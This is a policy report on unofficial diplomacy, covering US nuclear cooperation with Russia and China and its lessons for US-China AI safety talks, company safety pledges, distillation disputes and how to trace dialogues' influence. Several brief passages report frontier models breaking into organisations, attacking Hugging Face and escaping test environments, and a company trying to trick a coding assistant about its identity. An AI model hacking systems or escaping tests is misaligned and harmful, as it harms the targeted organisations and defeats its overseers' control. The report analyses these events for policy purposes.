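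- By 2007 the Energy Department had helped to improve security at 175 of 210 buildings in Russia and other countries, for $1.3 billion, according to GAO. The two departments had finished work at 62 of 97 planned warhead sites, for $920 million.

The figure of 175 buildings overstated the progress. GAO complained that the department called a building "secured" after quick, limited improvements that left out most of the protection against theft by employees, even though the department considered such theft one of its most pressing concerns. GAO also noted that the joint plan for finishing the work omitted two sites with vast amounts of material because Russia would not let the Americans in.

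In the book's epilogue, Hecker writes that none of the West's fears about the Russian nuclear complex came true. Nobody stole or sold a weapon, and losses of material were minimal. This outcome doesn't show how much the laboratories contributed, because Russia's government also recovered its finances and its control over the sites. The fences and cameras are better evidence of their work, since many of the sites had been poorly protected before.

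### How the work with Russia ended

Cooperation weakened for years before the governments stopped it. Access and money were both problems. According to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, the two sides argued about Russian taxes on American aid, a dispute that a 1999 Russian law was supposed to settle. Hagengruber also blames Washington, saying that as its officials became more involved, they wasted money, while companies and former officials tried to profit from the programme. Russia's security service grew stricter in response to what it saw as exploitation and "nuclear tourism".

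Liability caused a longer dispute. The Nunn–Lugar programme, created in 1991 by the two senators it is named after, paid for securing and dismantling Soviet weapons. Its legal basis was a 1992 agreement that protected the American government and its contractors from claims over accidents in Russia. Moscow accepted these terms when it badly needed help but later objected to them. In 2003 the dispute ended a smaller programme for the closed nuclear cities. Russia let the main agreement lapse in June 2013, and a narrower one replaced it, under which work on nuclear material could continue but the Pentagon's help with dismantling missiles and chemical weapons ended.

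Russia then seized Crimea, and from February 2014, Hecker writes, both governments refused to authorise meetings between their weapons scientists or let them attend each other's conferences. The United States was willing to continue security work but not to approve scientific cooperation, while Russia wanted the science and no longer wanted security projects in its own complex. Each government saw agreeing to the work the other wanted as a favour. At the end of 2014 Russia stopped nearly all the remaining joint work on securing its nuclear material. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2020) found that little was known about conditions at the sites since then, including whether Russia had maintained the American equipment.

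### The exchange with China

Contacts with Chinese weapons scientists began earlier and more informally. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, credits these contacts to Yang Fujia, a physicist at Fudan University in Shanghai with close ties to the weapons programme. In 1982 Yang arranged for Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, to visit the Lop Nur nuclear test site. The Chinese asked Agnew for help with permissive action links, which prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Washington had shared early designs of these devices with Moscow. American officials refused the Chinese request, citing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a decision Agnew thought short-sighted.

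These visits also produced intelligence. Agnew took rock samples home for Los Alamos to analyse. Of the five Americans who visited Lop Nur in 1990, three worked on foreign intelligence. Their hosts knew that only the other two were weapons scientists. The American Foreign Service Association says that what visitors learned about the geology and depth of the tunnels later helped the United States estimate the size of Chinese tests.

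In 1994 Hecker proposed a regular programme like the Russian one. Yang advised him not to mix the roles of scientist and official. As a scientist, he said, Hecker could deal with the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's warheads, but as an official he would have to deal with a military commission in Beijing.

A letter from Robert Einhorn, a State Department official, authorised the exchange between American and Chinese nuclear weapons laboratories in July 1994, but officials from six government bodies supervised it and kept it to arms control and the protection of nuclear material. The Chinese had proposed a much longer list of topics, including lasers, accelerators and shock waves. Hecker argued for starting with basic science, which he considers the best way to build trust, but most officials in Washington feared espionage and Chinese links to weapons programmes in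 Pakistan and North Korea. The Chinese also limited what they shared. While Hecker's team was visiting the academy that October, the academy carried out a nuclear test at Lop Nur, and he learned of it only later.

The exchange held five large workshops in its first two years, on subjects such as verification and export control, and joint projects began in 1997. In June 1998 the two sides spent a week in Beijing demonstrating how to guard and account for nuclear material.

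### The Cox Report

Congress, meanwhile, was investigating whether American satellite companies had helped to improve China's missiles. The House set up a committee under Christopher Cox in July 1998, according to the Arms Control Association, an American advocacy group. That October the committee extended its inquiry to the weapons laboratories. In 1995 an informant had brought documents to the CIA showing that China knew details of the W88, an advanced American warhead for submarine-launched missiles.

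The Cox Report, published in May 1999, accused China of stealing design information on the W88 and six other warheads, which China denied. The press had already reported that the FBI suspected Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage. After months in solitary confinement he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling secret information, and the judge apologised to him.

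Evidence that China stole secrets does not by itself show that the exchange leaked them. In April 1999, a government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah confirmed that China had obtained classified warhead information by espionage, which probably sped up its later weapons work. The panel thought China had more likely used the information to inform its own designs than to copy American ones. It also urged the government to assess the value of scientific contacts before giving them up.

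*The Cox Report and the US-China Arms Control Technical Exchange Program* (Di Capua, 1999) is the fullest defence of the exchange. The Cox committee suggested that the two countries' scientists were meeting without supervision, but Di Capua says that elaborate controls applied from the start. He worked on arms control at Livermore, one of the laboratories under attack, so he was not neutral, although six government bodies supervised the exchange, which supports his account. His paper appeared in *The Cox Committee Report*, a wider critique by Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues (1999), which found factual errors and unwarranted conclusions in the committee's report.

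The programme ended anyway. American officials discouraged further contact, and China cut off the Energy Department's laboratories. In 2004 Hu Side, a former head of the Chinese academy, told Hecker that he wanted to resume. The general in charge of China's weapons research would agree only if an American letter stated that the past cooperation had been "legal and mutually beneficial". Linton Brooks, who ran the US nuclear weapons agency, could get the Bush administration to agree to "legal" but not to "beneficial". The general would not give way, because many Chinese people had believed the Cox Report and concluded that their celebrated bomb designers were copyists.

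Cooperation moved to China's civilian institutes. Before the 2008 Olympics, the two countries improved protection at eleven facilities that held radioactive material. In 2014 the physicist Hui Zhang proposed reviving the laboratory exchange with less sensitive work, according to Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014), but the exchange did not resume. China's weapons scientists had been working with the Russian laboratories since the early 1990s, and in 2020 the academy's president described that cooperation as continuing. American and Chinese experts still meet unofficially. In July 2026 NTI, a Washington non-profit that works on nuclear dangers, held talks with Chinese partners near Beijing, at a nuclear security centre that the two governments had opened together ten years earlier (NTI, 2026).

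### What protects such work

Both the Russian and Chinese programmes needed official permission. The Chinese one had stricter controls than the early Russian work but still collapsed within months of a political attack. Permission seems to protect a programme only if officials will later defend it as useful, and by 2005 nobody in the Bush administration with enough authority would do so in writing.

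Reciprocity mattered too. Ryabev warned an American official that people would become suspicious if only one side gained. The Russians and Americans could meet as equals in physics because the Soviet Union had conducted 715 nuclear tests and the United States 1,054. China had conducted about 45, and its scientists had more to learn. The Americans did not let the Chinese scientists visit the Nevada test site in return for the trip to Lop Nur. The permitted subjects were also relevant to few of the Chinese scientists. Hu told Hecker that only about 100 of the academy's 20,000 employees worked on protecting nuclear material and related matters. In Russia, reciprocity faded as security projects came to look like American supervision of a country that no longer needed the money.

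Clear limits on sharing secrets were necessary, but they also kept the Americans away from some of the largest stores of Russian material. The specialists had plenty to discuss about container tests and fences without describing a bomb, and Hecker says that neither side's secrets were compromised.

Both programmes ended because they had too little domestic support. The Russian programme had survived arguments about taxes, access and liability, but it did not survive the conflict over Ukraine. The Chinese programme was only a few years old and had few defenders in Congress when it was drawn into a dispute that began over satellites. With more defenders it might have survived, because the evidence against the exchange itself was weak.

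RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) also cites the nuclear locks as a reason to want rivals' AI to be safer, and adds that experts who have worked together for years find it easier to cooperate when the need arises. But RAND suggests that it may be wiser to discuss how to manage risks and report incidents than to give technical help, which could also make Chinese AI more capable. Unlike a crash-proof container, which does not make a warhead more powerful, some AI safety methods also improve a model's performance. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of training a model on people's ratings of its answers.

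Following RAND's caution would mean starting AI contacts roughly as Washington started its exchange with China, with narrow subjects and little shared science. Hecker thinks Washington's approach was a mistake because it left only the subjects that interested the weapons scientists least.

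## Involving the AI companies

The nuclear weapons scientists worked in laboratories that answered to their governments, so officials knew what the laboratories had built and could end an exchange with an order. Private companies own most of the leading AI systems, and officials often depend on them to learn what the systems can do. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) quotes Gillian Hadfield, the legal scholar who later signed statements at the International Dialogues, as saying that the public and government leaders "lack visibility" into the risks of frontier models.

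AI developers know how they trained their models, what the models did in unpublished tests and which safeguards failed. The public knows that Anthropic's models broke into three organisations because Anthropic found out and disclosed it. Developers can also act on what a dialogue recommends. The scientists who met in London in April 2026 wanted dangerous models delayed, but only the company that trained a model can decide to delay it, unless a law requires the delay.

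Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment argued in May 2026 that the US government should work closely with developers in its talks with China, but remember that companies have their own interests. An American company may want rules that hold back a competitor, and a Chinese company may want evidence that chip controls are unfair.

### The Geneva meetings of 2023

In July and October 2023, scientists and policy experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere met in Geneva with experts from Tsinghua University and other Chinese state-backed institutions. The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation that works mainly on conflicts in the Middle East, convened the talks. They were secret until the Financial Times reported them in January 2024, citing several unnamed people with direct knowledge.

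No Chinese AI company seems to have taken part. ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not attend, and neither did Google DeepMind, though it received a briefing. Il Sole 24 Ore's headline, *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies*, is misleading because the developers were all on one side of the talks. One participant said that international safety standards were impossible without agreement among "this set of actors", and that others would follow if they agreed. The Chinese institutions may have been able to speak to their government, but they could not commit the companies that build most Chinese models.

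The participants discussed the dangers of AI, investment in safety research and possible technical cooperation. They also worked on policy proposals, which they say contributed to discussions around the UN Security Council's meeting on AI that July and the British summit at Bletchley Park in November. An Anthropic co-founder and Zeng Yi both addressed the Security Council, so ideas from Geneva could have reached it. But the proposals are not public, so outsiders cannot compare them with what governments later said. The timing also left little opportunity for influence, because the first meeting took place in the same month as the Security Council's and the second only weeks before the Bletchley summit, which British officials had been preparing since the spring or early summer.

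According to one participant, the White House and British and Chinese officials knew about the meetings in advance. That protected the companies from accusations of running their own foreign policy, although all three companies declined to comment when the story came out. The same participant said the group planned further talks on aligning AI systems with the laws and values of each society. Neither side would have to accept the other's values, which makes the subject easier to discuss but also lets a Chinese expert count political censorship as alignment.

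### What companies have promised

Companies have made public commitments that give conveners something more definite to discuss. The table shows four sets of them. The count of published safety frameworks comes from METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and most of the information on compliance in China comes from Concordia AI.

| Commitments | Signatories | Main duties | Evidence of compliance |
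|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul, May 2024 | 16 companies, and 20 since February 2025; the Chinese ones are Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI | Publish a safety framework, set limits on severe risks, withhold a model that would exceed them | 12 companies had published frameworks by December 2025, none of them Chinese |
| AI Safety Commitments, China, December 2024 | 17 Chinese companies | Create safety teams, test models before release, protect data and infrastructure, disclose limitations, study frontier risks | 43 brief and rather general descriptions of common practices |
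| Revised Chinese framework, July 2025 | The original 17 plus Honor, Sangfor, Vivo, Qi An-Xin and ZTE, though DeepSeek's position is disputed | As above, plus assessing misuse in dangerous fields and joining international exchanges | CAICT, the think tank that leads the effort, mostly publishes test results without naming companies |
| Commitments on AI agents, China, February 2026 | 13 Chinese companies | Safety of AI agents | No company-by-company results; in early 2026 CAICT found that many agents on personal devices did not reliably refuse unsafe tasks |

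The Seoul signatories made the strongest promise, which was to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set. They were to publish their frameworks before the Paris summit of February 2025. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) recounts that the organisers had approached several Chinese companies beforehand, but only Zhipu signed. Singer hoped that more would join in time for Paris. Three days before that summit, the British government added MiniMax and 01.AI to the list (MLex, 2025). Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek did not join.

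Ten months after the deadline, none of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework, while 12 of the other 17 had. AI Frontiers had found the same about the Chinese companies in October 2025 and called compliance elsewhere patchy. IBM, Samsung and the French company Mistral were among the others missing from METR's list. A published framework doesn't show that a company can control its models, since OpenAI had one when its models attacked Hugging Face.

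The Chinese companies promised less in December 2024. In the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), they promised to set "realistic safety risk baselines" but did not commit to holding back a model that failed to meet them. They also promised to prioritize the reliability of large models in areas such as education, finance and health care. Singer found wording that closely matched the Seoul commitments and thinks the drafters borrowed from them. He suggests they left out red lines because Beijing wanted to encourage the industry after treating technology companies harshly during the pandemic.

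The Chinese promises may deserve to be taken more seriously than their wording suggests. CAICT answers to the industry ministry, and Singer points out that the alliance's earlier recommendations and industry pledge, from 2019 and 2020, laid the foundation for binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The commitments on agents may also lead to binding rules. Concordia AI reports that TC260, the standards committee, made agent safety one of its priorities for 2026 weeks after companies signed the commitments. But the sudden popularity in China of OpenClaw, an AI agent that several government bodies had warned about, probably explains that decision at least as well.

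According to Concordia AI, CAICT also asked signatories to describe their safety teams and test data by 15 March 2025 and encouraged them to share their methods, pointing to OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks. The resulting summaries are too general to show what any one company does, so foreign participants still have to ask.

It is unclear who endorsed the 2025 revision. CAICT's announcement, which the Chinese cybersecurity site Secrss (2025) reposted, includes the full text but does not list signatories. AI Frontiers noted that DeepSeek was absent from this round, whereas Concordia AI counted the five new companies in addition to the original 17. Both could be right if CAICT's website kept the earlier names. Conveners can still quote in their invitations the supporters' promise to take part in global dialogues and exchange experience in assessing and reducing risks.

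Two important developers, Moonshot and StepFun, are on neither the 2024 list nor the list of additions. A dialogue that invited only signatories would leave out Moonshot, which makes one of the most capable Chinese models.

### Accusations of copying

Developers often use distillation legitimately, for instance to train a small model on the output of their own larger one. American companies complain that Chinese rivals distill their models without permission. In early 2025, OpenAI was banning accounts it suspected of this. In June 2026, Anthropic accused Alibaba of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to access its Claude models (Shepard, 2026, *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US*).

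In September, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made the same charge in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, the name Zhipu now uses abroad. They said the companies had extracted billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, from American systems since at least late 2024, and that the Chinese government probably knew. They also alleged that Moonshot used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model, and that MiniMax tried to trick Anthropic's coding tool into treating itself as a MiniMax product.

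The agencies got at least one set of dates wrong. They wrote that DeepSeek had distilled several American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but their list includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in late September 2025. DeepSeek updated its models several times, so the charge may be right in substance, but a Chinese participant could use the error to dismiss it.

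China's embassy in Washington called the accusations a "deliberate attack" on the country's AI industry. At least one company outside China has also trained on a competitor's output. Elon Musk admitted in court that his company xAI had done so with OpenAI's models, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns to copy American* (2026).

The dispute involves many of the companies that a safety dialogue needs. Four of the six accused companies signed the Chinese commitments of 2024, and MiniMax and Zhipu also signed the Seoul commitments. Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of StepFun, signed the International Dialogues' Shanghai statement in July 2025, as did an adviser to xAI. The agencies date StepFun's distillation to the following months. A convener that excluded the accused companies would have few leading Chinese developers to invite, but if it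 included them, American companies would have to meet with people they accuse of theft.

The dispute could also interfere with safety testing. The agencies advised American companies to alter their models' answers subtly when they suspect distillation. A Chinese laboratory that sends an American model thousands of test questions looks much like a distiller, and might receive altered answers without knowing it. Americans don't face this problem when testing Chinese open models, which they can download and run on their own computers.

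### Antitrust and export law

American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to restrain trade. Companies are unlikely to break it by comparing methods of testing for biological risks, but agreeing to delay a model would be riskier because it would limit what customers can buy. A safety motive may not be a defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. China's Anti-Monopoly Law also bars competitors from agreeing to restrict new technology, with some exceptions for the public interest.

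Companies could avoid much of this risk if governments required the delay. The "legal compact" that the London signatories called for would therefore suit both developers who want to wait but fear being sued and critics who distrust voluntary promises.

Export controls affect which companies take part as well as what their engineers may say. The United States put Zhipu on its Entity List in January 2025, eight months after Zhipu became the only Chinese company to sign the Seoul commitments. Huawei, SenseTime and iFlytek, which signed the Chinese commitments, were already on the list. An American company's lawyers may see little benefit in sending an engineer to meet staff from any of these companies.

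### American calls to slow down

In June 2026 Anthropic said that slowing AI development would probably be good. In September OpenAI's chief scientist called for "voluntary slowdowns" until developers had "shared safety bars", according to a column in the Jewish World Review. Chinese officials and experts have been unenthusiastic about such proposals. Gao Wen, for example, objected at the Hong Kong forum, and The Straits Times reports that Beijing opposes measures that could limit its ability to catch up.

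Chinese leaders don't object to restraint in general. At Davos in January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang warned against unchecked competition in AI and compared safety to the brakes that let a driver accelerate with confidence. But a pause at current levels would preserve an American lead. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made it easier to suspect that this is the aim. He wrote in his September essay calling for a slowdown that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the US and the world", which a Chinese executive could reasonably read as a request to stay behind.

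The American executives answer that a company in the lead gives up the most by slowing down. This argument would be more persuasive if they slowed first, or proposed a limit based on what a model can do. Under such a limit, a Chinese company could keep catching up until its own models reached the same level of danger. The companies would still need a test that both sides trusted, and they are unlikely to build one without meeting.

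### Contact between companies

There is little public evidence that American and Chinese developers discuss safety directly. Staff from both countries' companies contributed to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, and a few have signed the same statements at the International Dialogues. Industry representatives also attended the workshop on AI crises that Concordia AI and its partners held in Shanghai in 2025 under the Chatham House Rule. At that year's World AI Conference, Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, and Harry Shum, formerly of Microsoft, called for cooperation between the two countries. Schmidt suggested exchanging personnel and Shum wanted regular talks on particular topics, but neither still worked at the companies whose staff would have to take part.

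These are contacts between individuals at events that someone else organised, not a channel that one company's safety team could use to warn another's. Private channels may exist, but a company that disclosed one could be accused of helping China or of taking orders from Washington. The US agencies, meanwhile, have asked American developers to share intelligence with each other about Chinese distillation.

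The proposed system for governments to alert each other to AI incidents has the same gap. The Straits Times lists the lack of private-sector involvement among the system's weaknesses. A company will often be the first to know that its model has escaped a test, but it may delay telling its own government if it fears for its reputation or share price, and this would also delay any warning to the other government.

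Track II conveners could work on that delay without asking anyone to reveal a model. They could bring security staff from American and Chinese developers together for an exercise based on the Hugging Face attack, and ask each team whom it would call, after how many hours, and what it would refuse to say. Officials would learn from the answers how much warning to expect, and the staff would learn who does their job at the other companies.

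## Getting results to governments and tracing their influence

An exercise with the AI companies' security staff would help officials only if someone told them the results. Arguments about whether a dialogue achieved anything are usually about whether its results reached officials. Participants tend to believe the results did, but they can rarely prove it, because the talks were private and officials seldom explain where they got an idea.

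### Routes into government

Some participants already advise a leader, as Velikhov advised Gorbachev. Xue Lan, who advises China's State Council, gives the AI dialogues a similar link in Beijing. Advisers can pass on ideas without a report or an appointment, but this leaves little record, and they may present the ideas as their own.

Other participants have to brief officials, and must first work out which ones. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both the United States and China. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, has more experience of testing frontier models than almost any other American agency, but it cannot stop a company from releasing one. In April 2026 the White House pushed out the center's new head after four days, and in June officials reportedly told the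 center to pause publication of its evaluations. The national cyber director's office has more political authority but works mainly on defending networks. China has a similar problem, since no ministry clearly has the job of judging frontier models.

A team that briefs only one agency may reach people who understand the result but cannot act on it, or the reverse. If the dialogue was about nuclear misuse, the American team should also brief the National Nuclear Security Administration, which has worked with the national laboratories since April 2024 to test Anthropic's models for such risks in a top-secret setting.

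Participants can also take ideas with them into office, as Kissinger could after his years in Doty's group. In Washington this route depends on elections. According to Asia Society, neither the 2024 Geneva channel nor the State Department's special envoy post for emerging technology survived the change of administration. Much of what the officials involved had learned about their Chinese counterparts probably left with them. A convener can reduce this loss by inviting people who might serve under either party.

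Wording can spread without anyone passing it on directly. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* summarises a May 2026 essay from CICIR, the Chinese think tank that took part in the hacking talks. The essay cites the International AI Safety Report in arguing that managing AI risks has become a global issue. The influence is easy to trace here because the essay names its source. Standards committees seldom name theirs, so it is much harder to prove that one of them borrowed a phrase.

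Officials sometimes start the process themselves by asking participants to try out a proposal on the other side. They then learn mainly how the other side reacts to an idea the officials already had.

### Process tracing

Political scientists use process tracing to judge whether one event led to another in a single case. Nobody can rerun the 2024 Biden–Xi summit without the years of talks that came before it, so investigators look for evidence that any influence would have left along the way. Five checks are most useful for unofficial dialogues.

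- **Order of events.** Participants must have discussed the idea before officials adopted it. An earlier official paper with the same idea usually defeats the claim.
- **A named channel.** Somebody should be able to say who told whom, and when. "Policymakers were aware of our work" doesn't name a channel.
- **Matching words.** The official text resembles something from the dialogue. An unusual term, a specific number or a copied mistake counts for much more than a phrase that everyone uses.
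- **Testimony from the receiving side.** An official who admits to taking an idea from outsiders gives up some credit, so the admission carries more weight than the outsiders' own account. The official may still be flattering an old friend.
- **Rival explanations.** Something else may have produced the same decision. Soviet leaders accepted limits on missile defence after their scientists had heard the case for them at Pugwash, but their own system also worked badly.

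These checks differ in strength. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera uses "hoop test" for a test that a true claim must pass, and "smoking gun" for evidence that would be very unlikely to exist if the claim were false. The order of events is a hoop test, because a claim that fails it is almost certainly false, but one that passes may still be false. A minister's note telling staff to adopt the scientists' wording would be a smoking gun. Matching wording is usually neither a hoop test nor a smoking gun.

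### How much matching words prove

Suppose that scientists publish a statement and a ministry later issues a policy with similar wording. In this hypothetical example, an investigator thinks, before comparing the texts, that there is a 30 per cent chance that the statement influenced the policy. The chance of similar wording is 60 per cent if it did and 30 per cent if it did not, because the ministry's drafters read the same research and worry about the same accidents.

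Bayes' rule gives the probability of influence once the investigator has seen the match:

(0.30 × 0.60) ÷ (0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.30) = 0.18 ÷ 0.39 ≈ 0.46

The match has raised the probability of influence from 30 to about 46 per cent, so influence is still slightly less likely than not. If the shared phrase were so unusual that drafters working independently had only a 3 per cent chance of using it, the probability would be 0.18 ÷ 0.201, or about 90 per cent.

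An investigator who puts the probability that the scientists had influence at 46 per cent might next search for an internal memo that credits them. Such a memo might turn up 20 per cent of the time if they had influence and 1 per cent of the time if they did not. Finding it would raise the probability to about 94 per cent, but failing to find it would lower it only to about 41 per cent. Because a memo is unlikely to turn up even when the scientists had influence, claims about private talks are hard to prove and almost as hard to refute.

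### Five claims about influence

A claim below is graded "strong" if the receiving side confirms it and no other explanation fits the evidence as well. It is "plausible" if the order of events fits and a channel existed, but other explanations work about as well. It is "weak" if little supports it besides timing or the claimant's word.

| Claim | Who makes it | Their interest | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
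| Track two helped to restore US–China military talks in 2023 | Sarah Beran, a former White House official | She was about to lead an organisation that runs such dialogues | Strong that officials used track two, plausible that it helped |
| Track two made possible the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons | Jack Shanahan, a retired general | He takes part in the talks on military AI | Plausible as a contribution, weak as a necessary condition |
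| The 2023 Geneva meetings contributed to the Bletchley summit | Unnamed participants | They gain credit for their own meetings | Weak |
| The scientists' red lines shaped Chinese official texts | Analysts suggest a broader version | One of them has also written advice for conveners | Plausible for some wording, weak for the rest |
| Unofficial talks led to the official dialogue of 2026 | Members of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue | They gain credit for their own work | Weak for its existence, plausible for its agenda |

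### The military talks

After Pelosi visited Taiwan, China cancelled regional commanders' talks, defence policy talks and meetings on safety at sea with the United States. Beran told KPBS that American officials floated ideas for renewing these contacts in track two dialogues before Biden and Xi restored them at their November 2023 summit.

Beran's account is the best evidence in the five cases because it comes from an official who received the ideas, and it describes a specific use of them. An official would more naturally credit the formal negotiation, which she helped to run. But she may also have had a reason to credit track two, because when she spoke she was the incoming president of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, which runs several track two dialogues. She didn't name the dialogue, the people who floated the ideas or the Chinese reply, so nobody can compare the ideas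 with the terms that the two presidents announced.

Factors other than track two could well explain the agreement itself. Both presidents wanted a successful summit, and Washington had been asking all year for the military contacts to resume. China had refused to let its defence minister, Li Shangfu, hold talks with his American counterpart while Li was under US sanctions, and it dismissed him three weeks before the summit. Track two may have saved time in settling the format, but the talks would probably have resumed without it.

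### Human control of nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi made a statement on AI and nuclear weapons in Lima in November 2024. Before the September 2026 summit, Asia Society called it the only concrete understanding on AI between the U.S. and Chinese governments. Shanahan said the statement was "only possible by years of quiet dialogue" at the Track II level.

The timing is consistent with some influence. The Brookings–Tsinghua teams began meeting in 2019, worked through cases involving AI and nuclear weapons, and report a shared understanding very close to the leaders' words. But "human control" is a common phrase, and the US government had adopted the idea independently. The Pentagon's 2022 nuclear review committed the United States to keeping a human involved in decisions to use nuclear weapons. In May 2024 a State Department official publicly asked China and Russia to match the commitment that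 the United States, Britain and France had made.

Why Beijing agreed remains an open question. Concordia AI says the official Geneva meeting of May 2024 produced the agreement later that year. Its view deserves some weight because it organises unofficial meetings itself and would have good reason to credit them instead. But its explanation has gaps. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* says the Geneva round failed to make meaningful progress, and that Foreign Ministry officials led the Chinese side instead of technical experts. According to Asia Society, the officials came from the department that handles relations with North America, not the arms control department.

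Geneva and track two may both have contributed to the commitment. Fu Ying, the former vice-minister who led the Tsinghua team, could have told former colleagues that Chinese experts had examined the idea and found it safe. But Shanahan doesn't describe any such conversation, and a Chinese official's account of how the government approved the wording would support his claim far more than another American participant's. The evidence doesn't justify his word "only". Beijing gave up little by making the commitment, since no government is known to want a machine to decide on a nuclear launch, and Xi might have made it anyway.

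Bessent has since described a wider understanding between Trump and Xi. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying it covers "any military decisions". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) compares his account with the one from China's state news agency, which does not mention the military. Six months earlier, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua had proposed extending the nuclear understanding to other nuclear powers and working out its details. Bessent instead described an extension to conventional war, so his account gives little support for crediting Sun. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December, where they could put the understanding in writing.

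### Geneva and Bletchley

Britain announced the Bletchley summit in June 2023, a month before the first of the companies' secret Geneva meetings. This timing weakens the claim that the meetings contributed to the summit.

The group's proposals are still unpublished, but even a close resemblance to the Bletchley declaration would be weak evidence that the group influenced it. The governments at Bletchley warned about misuse and problems of control and alignment, which hundreds of scientists and executives had been discussing in public since that spring. The American companies also had easier ways to reach British ministers, who invited them to the summit.

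Officials reportedly knew about the meetings, which suggests a possible channel for influence, but they could have known without reading the proposals. The best evidence of influence would be an official recalling that a particular sentence came from the Geneva meetings.

### Red lines and Chinese official texts

Singer and colleagues suggest that the circle of scientists behind China's AI safety association may be influencing the leadership. Oliver Guest, one of Singer's co-authors, also co-wrote the guide for conveners of AI safety dialogues. It is easier to test whether scientists influenced a particular document. In March 2024 Chinese and Western scientists published their red lines in Beijing, and six months later TC260, the Chinese standards committee, issued the first edition of its AI Safety Governance Framework. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* found that the framework gave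 substantial attention to frontier risks.

The framework and the scientists' text share some wording. According to Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'*, the framework recognises that advanced AI might obtain resources, copy itself and seek power. Copying and power seeking are two of the scientists' five red lines. The scientists may have influenced the framework through the officials who heard them present their text and through Zhou Bowen, who now chairs a TC260 working group.

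But TC260's drafters could have found all three ideas elsewhere. In March 2023, a year before the Beijing meeting, OpenAI published a report on GPT-4 that discussed power seeking and described outside tests of whether the model could gather resources and copy itself. Human control was also official policy before the red lines. In October 2023, about two weeks before the first of the International Dialogues, Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative called for AI always to remain under human control.

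TC260 issued the third edition on 14 September 2026. According to the official notice, which Xinhua carried as *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the earlier editions put Xi's initiative into practice. The notice names two of the institutions that helped write the new edition, both connected with the cyberspace regulator. It does not mention dialogues with foreign scientists, though such a notice would probably not credit them anyway.

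TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says in its preface that AI has begun to show signs of improving itself, and asks whether its speed and direction might exceed what people can foresee and control. This is close to the scientists' red line on self-improvement, and closer still to what Zheng Nanning, the computer scientist who lectured the Politburo, said publicly in July 2025, though he and the drafters may have taken the phrase from a common source.

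Another match in wording links the committee to the leadership. In his July 2026 speech, Xi distinguished between "inherent and secondary risks", which DigiChina reads as a possible sign of concern about flaws in model design. TC260 sorts AI risks under the same two Chinese words, *neisheng* (内生) and *yansheng* (衍生), with risks from applications between them. This pairing is much less common than "loss of control", so it is better evidence of a link. It suggests that Xi's speechwriters used the committee's work, or that the same officials advised both. The match doesn't involve the scientists' statements.

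Other parts of the framework have no counterpart in the red lines. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, a Korean commentary, lists some of them, including threats to state ideology, "cognitive warfare" and a right not to be forced to take sides. The drafters also class supply cuts caused by other countries' export controls as an inherent safety risk of AI. The drafting committee, made up of 26 institutions working under the regulator, evidently had its own priorities and used the scientists' concerns where they fitted those priorities.

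Events are another competing explanation. On 1 September 2026, two weeks before the new edition came out, Wang Lihong, a senior official at the regulator, warned about frontier models that escape test environments and attack real systems. OpenAI's models had done that in July. An analyst on ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* attributed the change in Chinese thinking largely to the technology, and partly to groups inside China that raised the issues and got some attention from leaders. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, about the 2025 edition, said that academic debate seemed to have little influence on policy.

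TC260's other work supports the more sceptical view. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, the committee's September 2025 guidelines on responding to AI emergencies did not explicitly address frontier risks. If the scientists had gained real influence over the committee, these guidelines would have been an obvious place for it to show.

The red lines may have helped put self-replication and power seeking into the first edition. An easy next test would be to compare the people TC260 thanks in its acknowledgements with the signatories of the dialogues' statements, though a shared name would show only a possible route of influence.

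### The official dialogue of 2026

Hass and Kahl of Brookings titled their article on the Tsinghua dialogue *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. The title could mean that the unofficial talks helped bring about the official ones, or that they helped decide what the officials would discuss.

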